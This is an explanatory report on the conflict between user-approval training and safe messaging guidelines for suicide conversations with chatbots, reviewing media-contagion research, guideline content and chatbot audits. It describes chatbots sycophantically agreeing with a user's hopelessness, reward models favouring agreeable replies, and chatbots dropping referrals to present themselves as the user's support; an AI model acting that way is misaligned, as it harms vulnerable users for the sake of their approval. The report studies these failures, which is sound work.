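# Conflict between user approval and safe messaging guidelines in suicide and self-harm conversations

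## Suicidal thoughts, chatbots and training on user ratings

Safe messaging guidelines are advice from health bodies on how to communicate about suicide in ways that lower the risk of further suicides and encourage people to seek help. Many people now talk about suicide and self-harm with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose developers train them partly on what users like. What users like usually doesn't conflict with the guidelines, but it does when a person in distress likes a reply that the guidelines warn against. Training on that person's rating then pushes the chatbot away from the guidelines.

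Anyone in distress can call or text 988 in the United States or Canada, and the online directory Find A Helpline lists crisis lines in other countries.

Suppose a user writes that nothing in their life will improve, and a chatbot shows them two replies. The first agrees that things are hopeless. The second acknowledges how much pain they are in, asks whether they are safe, and suggests contacting someone, such as a friend or a crisis line. The user gives the first a thumbs-up because it made them feel more understood.

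Clinicians would rank the pair in the opposite order. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested a scoring guide called VERA-MH. To earn the top rating, a chatbot must ask at least one clear, direct question about safety when there are signs of risk, encourage human connection and professional care, and validate the user's experience without reinforcing suicidal thinking. Validating means acknowledging that a person's feelings are real and understandable, without necessarily agreeing with their conclusions. Agreeing with the user in a way that may reinforce harm gets the worst rating, as does shaming the user. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All six clinicians in the pool worked for Spring Health, which also employs the researchers, so outside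 clinicians might agree less.

The first reply is a case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Current chatbots seldom fail this plainly at the start of a conversation. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. In 99.7% of them, the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply. The chatbots differed more once the scripted user refused the help and asked to keep talking to the chatbot instead, which could happen up to ten times in a conversation. The least persistent chatbot almost always dropped the recommendation after the first refusal, while the most persistent was usually still making it after the tenth. Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner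 more often presented themselves as the user's source of support.

Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be. The most persistent one in their audit almost never asked about the user's safety once the subject had changed. The audit measured only behaviour, so it cannot show whether training on user ratings contributed to it. But it suggests looking for the conflict several messages into a conversation, after the user has made clear what they would rather hear.

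### Suicidal ideation, self-harm and crisis

Suicidal ideation means thoughts about ending one's life. Clinicians often grade its severity with the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale. The lowest level is a passive wish to be dead, with no thought of acting on it. The next level is active but non-specific thoughts of suicide, and the highest levels involve some intent to act, with or without a specific plan.

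Self-harm means deliberately hurting oneself, with or without a wish to die. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describe non-suicidal self-injury as a distinct behaviour that by definition lacks suicidal intent and can relieve acute emotional pain. But self-injury and suicidality often occur in the same person over time, and past self-injury is one of the more reliable indicators of later suicide risk. Someone who talks about self-injury may therefore also have suicidal thoughts.

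A crisis is a period of acute distress in which a person may soon be in danger and needs prompt help. Many people with suicidal ideation are not in crisis at any given moment, but Saltz and Leibowicz stress that people move toward crisis and back toward stability, sometimes within a single conversation. For that reason, some clinicians doubt the value of assigning people a risk level. Someone labelled low-risk may get worse within hours, while an intervention may harm a person labelled high-risk who is already past the worst and no longer needs it. Ratings have a similar problem, because a thumbs-up given during a crisis stays in a company's data long after the person feels differently.

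Most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites federal figures in which about 13.2 million US adults, or 5.2%, reported serious thoughts of suicide. Almost 50,000 people in the US died by suicide in 2023, according to Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), an essay by the clinical social worker Stacey Freedenthal. That is roughly one death for every 260 adults who reported such thoughts. The ratio is crude because the deaths include minors and the two counts come from different sources, but no plausible correction would change the conclusion. Even among people whom clinicians consider at high risk, the great majority survive. Treatment also helps. Dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to tolerate distress and manage intense emotion, has some of the strongest evidence for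 reducing suicide attempts and self-injury.

### How companies train an assistant

In a 2025 post about sycophancy, OpenAI outlined how it makes the models behind ChatGPT, and the outline fits other companies' assistants reasonably well.

1. **Pretraining.** The developer has a neural network predict the next fragment of text, over and over, across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in almost any voice. It has no particular tendency to be helpful or careful.
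2. **Example replies.** The developer then trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses, which people or existing models have written. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model produces replies, each reply gets a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely. The score is the reward signal, and OpenAI draws its reward signals from a variety of sources.

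If a user writes that they see no hope, a base model might continue with comfort, an argument, or more despair, since people have written all of these. Training on example replies narrows the range. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts. No set of examples covers every turn a conversation can take, but reinforcement learning lets a developer shape behaviour in situations for which nobody wrote an example reply.

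People can't score millions of replies by hand, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would score a reply, and use its predictions instead. Any bias in the human scores carries over to the predictions. Saltz and Leibowicz note that reward models trained on human feedback favour agreeable replies, and they single out suicide and self-harm as a setting where this may do harm.

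User ratings are only one part of a chatbot's training, however. Anthropic says in *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2025) that it rewards its Claude models using both human preference data and data it generates from its own view of Claude's ideal character, with in-house experts advising on sensitive conversations. The weight given to each source matters a great deal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model and attributed the update's flattery to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

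### Approval and engagement

"Human feedback" is a loose phrase, and it lumps together judgments from people in very different positions.

Some of the feedback used in training comes from raters whom the company recruits and instructs. These raters are not in the middle of a crisis, and the company can instruct them to mark down a reply that agrees with a user's hopelessness. Some raters are specialists. Clinicians working with OpenAI reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations, and they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Expert scores are therefore noisy too, but they at least measure whether a response is desirable rather than whether the user liked it.

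User approval consists of signs that the person in the conversation liked a reply. The simplest is a thumbs-up, which comes only from users who bother to click. A side-by-side preference, where the product shows two replies to the same message and the user picks one, is a little more informative. Companies also use preferences to check a change before releasing it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a test of short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to the next. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with the notes and replies without them. This suggests that the notes did not make ordinary chats worse for users, but it does not show what people in crisis would have preferred.

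Companies can use user feedback to test models instead of rewarding them in training. Anthropic took conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles that users had shared through its feedback button, and had newer models continue them partway through to test whether they could recover from an older model's poor handling. Anthropic, rather than its users, decided what counted as a good reply.

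Unlike user ratings, engagement measures how much a person uses a product, in messages, session length or return visits. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) puts less emphasis on time spent and clicks than on whether users did what they came to do. The company says it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful.

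Return visits are probably a reasonable sign of quality for many users, but they are less reliable for people in distress, who may come back because the chatbot helped or because they feel unable to talk to anyone else. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had used AI for emotional support. Most were already in clinical care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people. Participants who had experienced suicidal ideation in the past year reported relying on AI more than the others, and also reported more AI behaviour that could facilitate harm. The survey collected people's recollections at a single point in time, so it can't establish that the replies caused anything. It does show that heavy use and bad replies can occur together,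 which makes return visits a poor measure of quality in this group.

Approval has a similar weakness as a measure of benefit. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a national survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, found that 91.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice considered the advice somewhat or very helpful. McBain and colleagues caution that these ratings may reflect the chatbots' sycophancy more than the quality of the advice.

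Participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues ranked honesty above warmth, which suggests that distressed users don't simply want flattery. But the more severe their condition, the less they wanted escalation to crisis services. If their ratings follow that preference, the people most likely to need crisis referrals will rate them lowest.

### How many people discuss suicide with chatbots

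The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI, which said in October 2025 that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society puts the number of people in this group at 1.2 million a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages meet a broader standard, which includes implicit signs and ideation without a plan.

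The 0.15% covers fewer people than headlines suggest when they call it the number who "talk about suicide" with ChatGPT. It excludes people who mention a passing wish to be dead but no plan or intent, and people who hide what they are thinking. Freedenthal notes that many people with suicidal thoughts tell nobody, though she suspects that they disclose more to a chatbot than to another person. The figure is also weekly and limited to one company's product, and the number of different people over a year could be much higher.

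OpenAI's system also makes errors in the other direction. The company says the system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, and warns that its estimates may "change materially" as its methods improve. Because the event is so rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of the users who showed no signs of suicidal intent would flag more than thirty times the share that OpenAI reported. The company must have used something far stricter, or corrected for the errors afterwards. Its post gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how far off the 0.15% might be.

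OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in February, but the company has not published a newer share than the 0.15%. If that share still held, it would mean about 1.35 million people a week, though this is an extrapolation from an old rate. In May 2026 the company again called such cases rare without giving a percentage.

Estimates of how common mental health conversations are depend heavily on the definition used. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied two definitions to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. In 0.21% of them, a real person explicitly sought help for a psychological problem, while 4.90%, 23 times as many, contained any mental health content. Both figures cover mental health in general, so neither is an alternative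 to OpenAI's estimate.

Surveys find much wider use because their questions are much broader. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites a nationally representative survey in which 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health. Among the young people surveyed by McBain and colleagues in November 2025, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier, and nearly two-thirds of those users had told no one. The question was about feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed and did not mention suicide. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (August 2026), Heo, McBride and colleagues wrote that the rate at which people would turn to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts was unknown. Their study can't supply a national figure because it had only 58 participants, all selected for significant depression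 or anxiety.

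## Evidence that communication about suicide can raise or lower risk

Safe messaging guidelines are based on the premise that what people read, watch or hear about suicide can affect whether they attempt it, though only as one influence among many, because no suicide has a single cause. Researchers have tested this premise for about fifty years, mostly by studying news reports, television and films. Suicide contagion, or the Werther effect, is a rise in suicidal behaviour after exposure to another suicide or to accounts of one. The Papageno effect is a fall in suicidal thoughts or behaviour after exposure to stories of people who came through a crisis.

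### From Phillips to the 2020 meta-analysis

*The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) traces the debate over whether stories about suicide lead to imitation back to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), which contemporaries blamed for imitative deaths across Europe. In 1897, the sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that imitation was too rare to change a country's suicide rate, and that stopping newspapers from printing suicide stories would be useless. In 1974, the sociologist David Phillips reported that suicides in the United States rose after the *New York Times* published stories about suicide. He called this the Werther effect, after Goethe's novel.

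Later researchers mostly kept Phillips's basic approach of comparing the number of deaths before and after a publicised suicide. Of the 98 original studies that Domaradzki reviewed, 69 found a harmful effect, 16 found none and nine had mixed results. The remaining four found a protective effect after newspaper strikes had stopped the stories or the media had adopted reporting guidelines. By contrast, only 36% of the 55 studies in a 2005 review had found a Werther effect. Tallies like these are a poor guide, because they count careful and careless studies equally and don't show how large any effect is.

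A meta-analysis pools the numerical results of several studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The standard meta-analysis on news reporting is *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), published in the BMJ. Thirty-one studies qualified for the review, but the researchers judged 11 to be at serious risk of bias and excluded them from the main analyses. Each estimate uses a different subset of the other 20. Other writers often summarise the findings more broadly, as 31 studies showing a 13% rise in suicides after media reports and, when reports named the suicide method, a 30% rise in suicides by that method. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, by Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021), summarises them in roughly this way.

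| What the media reported | Studies | Change in suicides afterwards (95% confidence interval) | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's death by suicide | 14 | 13% more suicides in total (8% to 18%) | 28 days |
| The method a celebrity used | 11 | 30% more suicides by that method (18% to 44%) | 28 days |
| Suicide in general | 5 | 0.2% more per additional article (−0.3% to 0.8%) | 1 day |

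The 13% figure applies only to reporting on celebrity suicides. For reporting in general, the meta-analysis found no clear change, but it's easy to read too much into that result. The general estimate is per article, while the celebrity estimate compares periods with and without a celebrity's death. At the upper end of the general estimate's confidence interval, ten additional articles would be associated with about 8% more suicides. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also say they can't exclude harm from particular types of reporting, because the five studies combined every kind of article, including stories of recovery that may have prevented deaths.

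To see what 13% means, take a country where 1,000 people would ordinarily die by suicide in four weeks. After a 13% rise, 1,130 would. The United States records almost 50,000 such deaths a year, or about 3,800 in 28 days, so a rise of that size would mean roughly 500 additional deaths, and the confidence interval runs from about 300 to 700. For any one person the change is tiny, around 1.5 additional deaths per million people. An earlier meta-analysis of 10 studies came out somewhat higher, at 2.6 per million in the month after a celebrity's death. (Domaradzki gives this as 2.6 per 100,000, which is ten times too large.)

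### Single countries and fictional deaths

South Korea has the highest suicide rate in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and publishes deaths by day, which makes it a good place to look for short-lived effects. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, examined 13 heavily reported celebrity deaths between 2005 and 2018. Their model has the form

log(μ) = Σ βₖRₖ + controls

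where μ is the expected number of suicides on a given day, and Rₖ equals 1 if that day falls k days after a celebrity's death and 0 otherwise. Negative values of k cover the ten days before it. The controls include season, day of the week, weather, unemployment and stock prices. Raising e to the power βₖ gives the ratio of suicides on day k to the number the controls alone would predict. On the fourth day the ratio was 1.288, or 29% more than predicted.

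Suicides rose by an average of 19% over the ten days after a celebrity's death. At South Korea's usual 37 suicides a day, that is roughly 70 additional deaths for each celebrity death. This ten-day average is much more reliable than the 16.4% first-day rise that the abstract leads with, which is one of the weaker results because it misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A second Korean study needs more caution. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The Werther effect following the suicides of three korean celebrities (2017–2018)*, tracked suicides for ten weeks after the deaths of three pop singers, the last two of whom died in 2019 despite the dates in the title. The increases reported in the abstract, to 1.21, 1.30 and 1.28 times the usual suicide rate, are from the single highest week in each period. Averaged over ten weeks, suicides after the first singer's death were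 about 4% above the same weeks of other years, which could easily be chance. The averages after the other two deaths were 15% and 12% higher. But those singers died six weeks apart, so the two periods overlap, and their highest weeks are almost the same seven days in December. The study therefore shows a clear rise after the later deaths but can't determine how much of it is due to each.

Pitman and colleagues studied suicides in England and Wales after the actor Robin Williams died by suicide in August 2014. Similar analyses in the United States, Canada and Australia had found about 10% more suicides than expected over the following months. England and Wales had 2,051 suicides from August to December, 5% more than the expected 1,949 but within the model's range of ordinary variation.

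Williams may have been less popular in Britain, where one of his best-known films took $0.55 per head, compared with $0.84 in North America. British coverage may also have been more restrained, although British journalists criticised it heavily at the time. Pitman and colleagues admit that they are speculating. The 5% excess could still be a real effect, since a rise of that size would be hard to tell from chance variation in a country with about 400 suicides a month. But it suggests that heavily covered celebrity suicides don't produce the same rise everywhere.

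The evidence on fiction is more limited. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner et al., 2021) found 12 studies and judged only four to be at less than serious risk of bias. Two of the four measured suicide deaths, with a pooled estimate of an 18% rise among young people (confidence interval 9% to 27%). Both concerned the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*, and both were led by researchers who also worked on the meta-analysis. The other two measured suicide attempts. Their pooled estimate was a 33% rise, but the confidence interval ran from a 16% fall to a 109% rise, so it doesn't establish whether attempts rose or fell.

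The wider set of studies also showed signs of publication bias, and an earlier meta-analysis by another researcher had found no imitation after fictional suicides. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object that the earlier meta-analysis mixed incompatible designs and left out important studies. That criticism seems fair, but their own estimate for deaths is effectively about one series, and applying it to fiction in general would be a mistake.

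### How exposure might raise risk

Researchers usually propose three mechanisms, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The first is identification with the person who died. People may respond more strongly to the death of someone they admire or resemble, and in South Korea men and women each responded more to the deaths of celebrities of their own gender. Suicides there rose by an average of 34% over ten days among people aged 10 to 29, but did not rise among people over 70. In the 2020 meta-analysis, suicides rose by 17% after entertainers' deaths and by 8% after the deaths of other celebrities. The prominence of the deaths may explain part of this difference, because the studies of entertainers often followed a single death, and researchers probably devote a whole study to one death when it was unusually prominent.

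A trial gives more direct evidence, although of a protective effect. In *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, Braun, Till and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 299 adolescents to watch either a boy describing how he came through a suicidal crisis or the same boy talking about nutrition and fitness. The video about the crisis reduced suicidal ideation, and identification with the boy statistically accounted for some of that reduction.

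Normalisation means that coverage makes suicide seem an acceptable way of dealing with difficulties. Death statistics don't measure attitudes, so they are only indirect evidence of this. Total suicides rise after a celebrity's death, which suggests that coverage does more than spread information about methods, but identification with the celebrity would explain the rise just as well as normalisation. The adolescents who watched the recovery video had less favourable attitudes to suicide afterwards, and the change was still there four weeks later. They had started with somewhat more favourable attitudes than the control group, though the analysis adjusted for this. Stories can evidently shift attitudes in a helpful direction. The trial could not test whether harmful stories shift them the other way, or whether changes in attitude lead to changes in behaviour.

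The third mechanism is that a report describing a method may make it come to mind more easily for someone already thinking about suicide. The 30% figure in the 2020 meta-analysis fits this, as does Ha and Yang's separate analysis of nine celebrities who had died by the same method. Suicides by that method rose by 43% on average over ten days, and suicides by other methods did not rise significantly.

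The total number of suicides rose, so the increase can't be explained only by people who would have died anyway changing method. That would have lowered deaths by other methods and left the total level. Kim and colleagues cite a count in which 99.6% of media reports on the two 2019 deaths left out the method, and suicides still increased. Information about the method therefore can't be the whole explanation either, although some people may have learned it elsewhere.

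### Does the reporting cause the rise?

Domaradzki concludes that the relationship is "causal and real", but the 2020 meta-analysis lists as a limitation that it could not test causality.

These are ecological studies, which compare whole populations instead of following individuals, so nobody knows whether the people who died had seen the reports. Those who think the coverage contributed to the deaths can point to the patterns by gender, age and method, which would be a strange coincidence if it had played no part. They can also point to studies of individuals, which found worse mood and more suicidal thoughts after exposure to suicide-related media, especially in people who had previously considered suicide. But those studies mostly measured thoughts rather than behaviour.

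Confounding is another worry. Something else may have raised suicides at the same time, or people may have been reacting to the loss of someone they loved rather than to the fact that it was a suicide. Ha and Yang tested the second possibility with ten celebrities who died from illness or accidents, and found no rise in suicides afterwards. This is the best single piece of evidence in the dispute, but the comparison is uneven. The ten include two politicians in their eighties, whose deaths presumably shocked young people less.

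Ha and Yang also moved the dates of the suicides by 30, 60 and 90 days and found no significant effect at the false dates. This offers limited reassurance because the paper also reports that the rise still averages 14% over 40 days, so a test using dates only 30 days late should have detected part of it.

In South Korea, celebrity suicides that received more coverage were followed by larger and longer rises in suicides, and a Japanese study found increases only after deaths that drew a large reaction on Twitter. A causal effect of coverage would produce this pattern, but the celebrities who get the most coverage are also the best loved, so the effect of coverage is hard to separate from that of the public's attachment to them.

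Publication bias may also affect this evidence, because journals and researchers tend to publish striking results and leave null ones unpublished. In *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention*, a review of 56 articles, Sisask and Värnik (2012) had already warned of reporting bias. In the 2020 meta-analysis, studies with small or null effects seemed to be missing from the celebrity analysis, and a statistical test supported this (p = 0.01). The same test found no sign of missing studies for the 30% figure. Adding the weaker studies lowered the 13% figure to 10%, as did dropping two of the three studies about Robin Williams. Neither check can account for unpublished results, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues accept that their estimate may be too high.

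They also say the 13% figure may be too low for some deaths, because several studies included regional politicians whom most people had never heard of. The underlying results varied so much that no single figure could describe them all. Prominent coverage of a celebrity's suicide seems very likely to cause some additional deaths, but the 13% is best treated as a rough average over very different events, and it is probably somewhat too high.

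### Stories of recovery

In 2010, Niederkrotenthaler and other researchers found slightly fewer suicides after news items about people who had survived a suicidal crisis. They called this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who comes through such a crisis after three boys talk to him. Studies since then have mostly been randomised trials. Researchers can ethically assign people to read a hopeful story but not a harmful one, so the evidence that stories can protect people has a firmer causal basis than the evidence that they can do harm. However, the trials use a weaker outcome, because they measure answers to questionnaires and not suicides.

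In a study with a typical design, summarised by the health research website National Elf Service, researchers randomly assigned 266 adults with recent suicidal ideation or a recent suicide attempt to read one of three articles. One featured a person who had been suicidal, another featured a mental health expert, and the third was unrelated to suicide.

Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, pooled individual participant data from trials of this kind. Eight trials with 2,350 participants qualified. The main analysis used six of them and included only the 569 participants considered vulnerable, usually defined as having above-average suicidal ideation for their trial. Suicidal ideation was lower among those who had seen a recovery story, with a standardised mean difference of −0.22 (−0.39 to −0.04). The average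 person in the recovery-story group had less ideation than about 59% of the control group.

This effect is small, and it shrinks when the analysis includes more people or more kinds of stories. Across all participants in the six trials, the difference was −0.06 and compatible with zero. Including stories told by peers and professionals gave a difference of −0.13 for vulnerable participants, also compatible with zero. The stories produced no clear change in willingness to seek help. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues had planned to report results by level of vulnerability, and decided to make vulnerable participants the main analysis only after registering the study. They disclosed the change and gave a sensible reason, that vulnerable people matter most for prevention, but the main result would have been weaker without it.

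The trials also don't show that the benefit lasts. Four of the eight measured it immediately after exposure, two after a week and two after four weeks. In the trial by Braun and colleagues, suicidal ideation fell by 0.09 points more in the recovery group than in the control group, on a scale from 1 to 6. Four weeks later the difference was still 0.09, but the estimate was less precise and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). Braun and colleagues write in their abstract that the effect was not maintained. It may have faded, or the trial may have been too small to confirm that it persisted.

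People likely to have crisis conversations may not all respond to recovery stories in the same way. Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, gave 172 patients, nearly all in hospital, either a recovery story or an unrelated article. Suicidal ideation was slightly lower a week later among patients with depression and other mood disorders (a standardised difference of −0.15), but slightly higher straight after reading among patients with other diagnoses (0.19). These subgroups were small and the finding needs repeating, but it is a reason not to assume that a hopeful story suits everyone.

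In the same trial, patients who had just read the recovery story were in a slightly worse mood than the control group, but also more willing to call a crisis line. Both differences were gone within a week. If patients had given the story a thumbs-up or thumbs-down right after reading it, their worse mood might well have lowered its ratings, even though it encouraged them to seek help.

More recent work has moved away from newspaper articles. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) reports that posts by a fictitious influencer who had recovered from suicidal ideation had a preventive effect. In *A "Papageno" Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults* (2025), Harness, Gardner and colleagues showed filmed interviews to young adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past month. In the films, other young adults described how they had come through a suicidal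 crisis. The pilot had no control group, so it can show whether viewers found the films acceptable but not whether the films helped.

### From media stories to a private conversation

None of these studies observed a conversation with a chatbot, and some excluded the nearest equivalents. Domaradzki left out research on the internet and social media, and the 2020 meta-analysis left out studies of online searches because they don't separate people looking for help from people looking for encouragement to die.

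The population method would also be hard to apply because it needs a date on which many people were exposed at once. According to the meta-analysis of fiction, streaming already blurs that date, since viewers can watch whenever they like. Private conversations have no common date, and each contains different words. A chatbot could seriously harm a small number of people without visibly changing national statistics, so flat statistics would not show that chatbots are safe.

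The mechanisms apply to chatbots to different degrees. Either a newspaper or a chatbot could make information about a method more available to someone, so that part of the evidence probably transfers best. Normalisation is also plausible if a chatbot treats suicide as a reasonable answer to a person's problems. The effect might be stronger than in a news story because the reply is about the user's own life, but this is a guess and no study here measures it. Identification fits less well because an ordinary assistant's reply usually doesn't describe another person's death, so the user has nobody to identify with. A role-played character or a story that the user asks for could change that.

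Unlike an article, a chatbot can also ask whether the user is safe, notice that a recovery story has made things worse, and try something else. But it can also go along with a user's hopelessness over many messages. For these reasons, neither the 13% nor the −0.22 should be read as an estimate of the effect of a chatbot's reply.

The chatbot audits and surveys described earlier are closer to the setting, but they relied on scripted users or on what people remembered, so they did not measure how replies affected users' suicide risk. Researchers could fill part of this gap with randomised trials that assign consenting adults to different safe styles of reply and measure suicidal ideation over the following weeks, much as the Papageno trials did. They could not randomly assign anyone to an unsafe reply, and they would probably have to exclude people in immediate danger, as the trial with psychiatric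 patients did. Evidence of harm would therefore have to come from linking real conversations to what happened to the users afterwards, which would involve the same confounding problems that Werther research has had since 1974.

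## What safe messaging guidelines say and how far they fit a private conversation

Health bodies first wrote safe messaging guidelines for journalists, who publish one text for many readers and rarely learn how each reader took it. A chatbot writes for one person, who can reply. Only some of the rules for journalists carry over to that setting, and they leave out things that matter in a conversation, such as asking questions.

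### The rules for journalists

The main international reference is *Preventing suicide* (2023), which the World Health Organization wrote with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. It is the fourth version of a resource dating from 2000 and lists six dos and eight don'ts. Most national guidelines resemble it, and most are voluntary.

The guidance focuses most on the suicide method, which journalists should not describe or show. If editors decide they must mention it, they should do so once, in general terms, in the middle of the story. Unusual methods call for extra caution because a report may introduce people to a method they had not known about. Locations also call for caution, since coverage can give a place a reputation that draws others to it. Journalists should also not use photographs, recordings or links from the scene, or report what a suicide note said.

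Another group of rules limits how much attention a story gets. A newspaper should put it on an inside page, a broadcaster should not lead with it, and neither should keep repeating it. Headlines should leave out the word "suicide" unless the article is about prevention. The World Health Organization also warns against flooding a community with stories about suicide, even helpful ones.

The rules on language cover both vocabulary and what a story implies. Journalists should write "died by suicide" instead of "committed suicide", which implies a crime, and should never call an attempt successful or unsuccessful. A story should not make suicide look like a common reaction to life's difficulties or a workable solution to them. It also should not attribute a death to one cause, such as the end of a relationship, because a reader in the same situation may identify with the person who died.

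Journalists should report how people came through suicidal crises, preferably several people with different backgrounds, so that more readers can identify with someone. They should avoid making anyone's recovery look heroic or miraculous, because a reader in crisis may feel unable to match it. In every story, they should tell readers where to get help, ideally at the beginning, and list only a few services, since a long list can overwhelm people or leave them unsure which one to contact.

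Journalists should also lead with facts and avoid repeating myths, because readers tend to remember the myths. The guidance itself ends with several pages of myths and facts, although it says this format is best avoided. The remaining three rules are to take particular care with celebrity deaths, with bereaved people and others who have lived through suicidal crises, and with journalists' own wellbeing.

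### Guidance for people who reply online

Guidance for online communities comes closer to a chatbot's situation, because it covers what to write back to someone who may be suicidal.

*#chatsafe* (Thorn, McKay and colleagues, 2023), the second edition of a guide from the Australian youth mental health organisation Orygen, is written for people aged 12 to 25. Much of it applies the media rules to social media posts. For replies, it suggests acknowledging the person's feelings, saying exactly what in their post caused concern, telling them that you care, and then letting them explain in their own words, without judgement or interruption. It says not to compare their distress with anyone else's, accuse them of seeking attention, or express support for suicide. The person replying can end the conversation by encouraging them to contact a helpline or a professional. The guide also tells young people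 that their role is not to provide therapy, and that getting someone urgent help matters more than keeping a promise of secrecy.

This advice rests on agreement among panels of experts and young people. In *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online*, Robinson, Thorn and colleagues (2023) recruited 29 suicide prevention professionals and 74 young people, most of whom had experienced self-harm or suicidal thoughts. An item entered the guide only if at least 80% of each panel voted for it, and 191 of 454 items met that threshold. Only 58% of the young people completed both rounds of voting. This agreement shows that the advice seems sensible to people who know the subject, but not that it helps those who receive it.

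The National Suicide Prevention Alliance's *Responding to suicidal content online* (2021) is for people who run online communities for adults in England and Wales. It advises moderators to use short sentences, reflect back what the person has written, and let them know that it is all right to feel as they do. It also advises them not to demand reasons or offer solutions. Its examples of what not to say include telling people to cheer up or think of their family, or that they have a lot to live for. It allows template messages but warns that careless use can make someone in crisis feel rejected or ignored.

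The National Suicide Prevention Alliance also separates public replies from private ones. It says a moderator should send a single supportive reply in public and remove unsafe content. Conversations should always take place in private, because they may turn to things that would be unsafe for other members to read.

### Do guidelines change reporting or save lives?

Guidelines seem to change what journalists write. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies from 11 countries that compared reporting before and after guidelines came out. Articles published afterwards were 1.33 times as likely to leave out the suicide method (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.53). If 60 of every 100 articles had left it out before, about 80 would do so afterwards. Articles were also 1.56 times as likely to give accurate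 facts about suicide and 1.16 times as likely to avoid a single-cause explanation, though publication bias may have inflated the last figure.

The studies showed no clear change for the other recommendations. Articles may have become much more likely to include where to find help, but the confidence interval runs from slightly less likely to 13 times as likely. The prominence of stories hardly changed.

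Only three of the studies measured suicides, one in Austria and two in Canada. Together they show a suicide rate 3% lower after guidelines came out, with an interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. Scotti Requena and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original studies, conclude that guidelines cause no harm and probably do some good. The numbers alone don't establish either point, although it is hard to see how leaving out a method could lead to more deaths. The three results also differed so much that their average means little. Suicides fell substantially in Austria, mostly in regions where newspapers worked closely with the guidelines' developers, while some journalists in Canada opposed the guidelines.

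The most famous evidence comes from Vienna, where suicides in one public setting had risen since 1984 amid sensational newspaper coverage. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued media guidelines and campaigned for newspapers to follow them, and coverage changed markedly. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting*, report that suicides and attempts in that setting fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of 1987. The number was still low in 1996.

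A later scoping review gives the counts behind that percentage, a fall from 19 to 3. Numbers this small vary a lot by chance, and the campaign began when they were unusually high, so some decline was likely anyway. But chance would not usually keep them low for nine years. An earlier analysis of the same setting provides a stronger objection. It found no significant association between clusters of suicides and media reports, though we would expect the two to coincide if reports had been driving the deaths.

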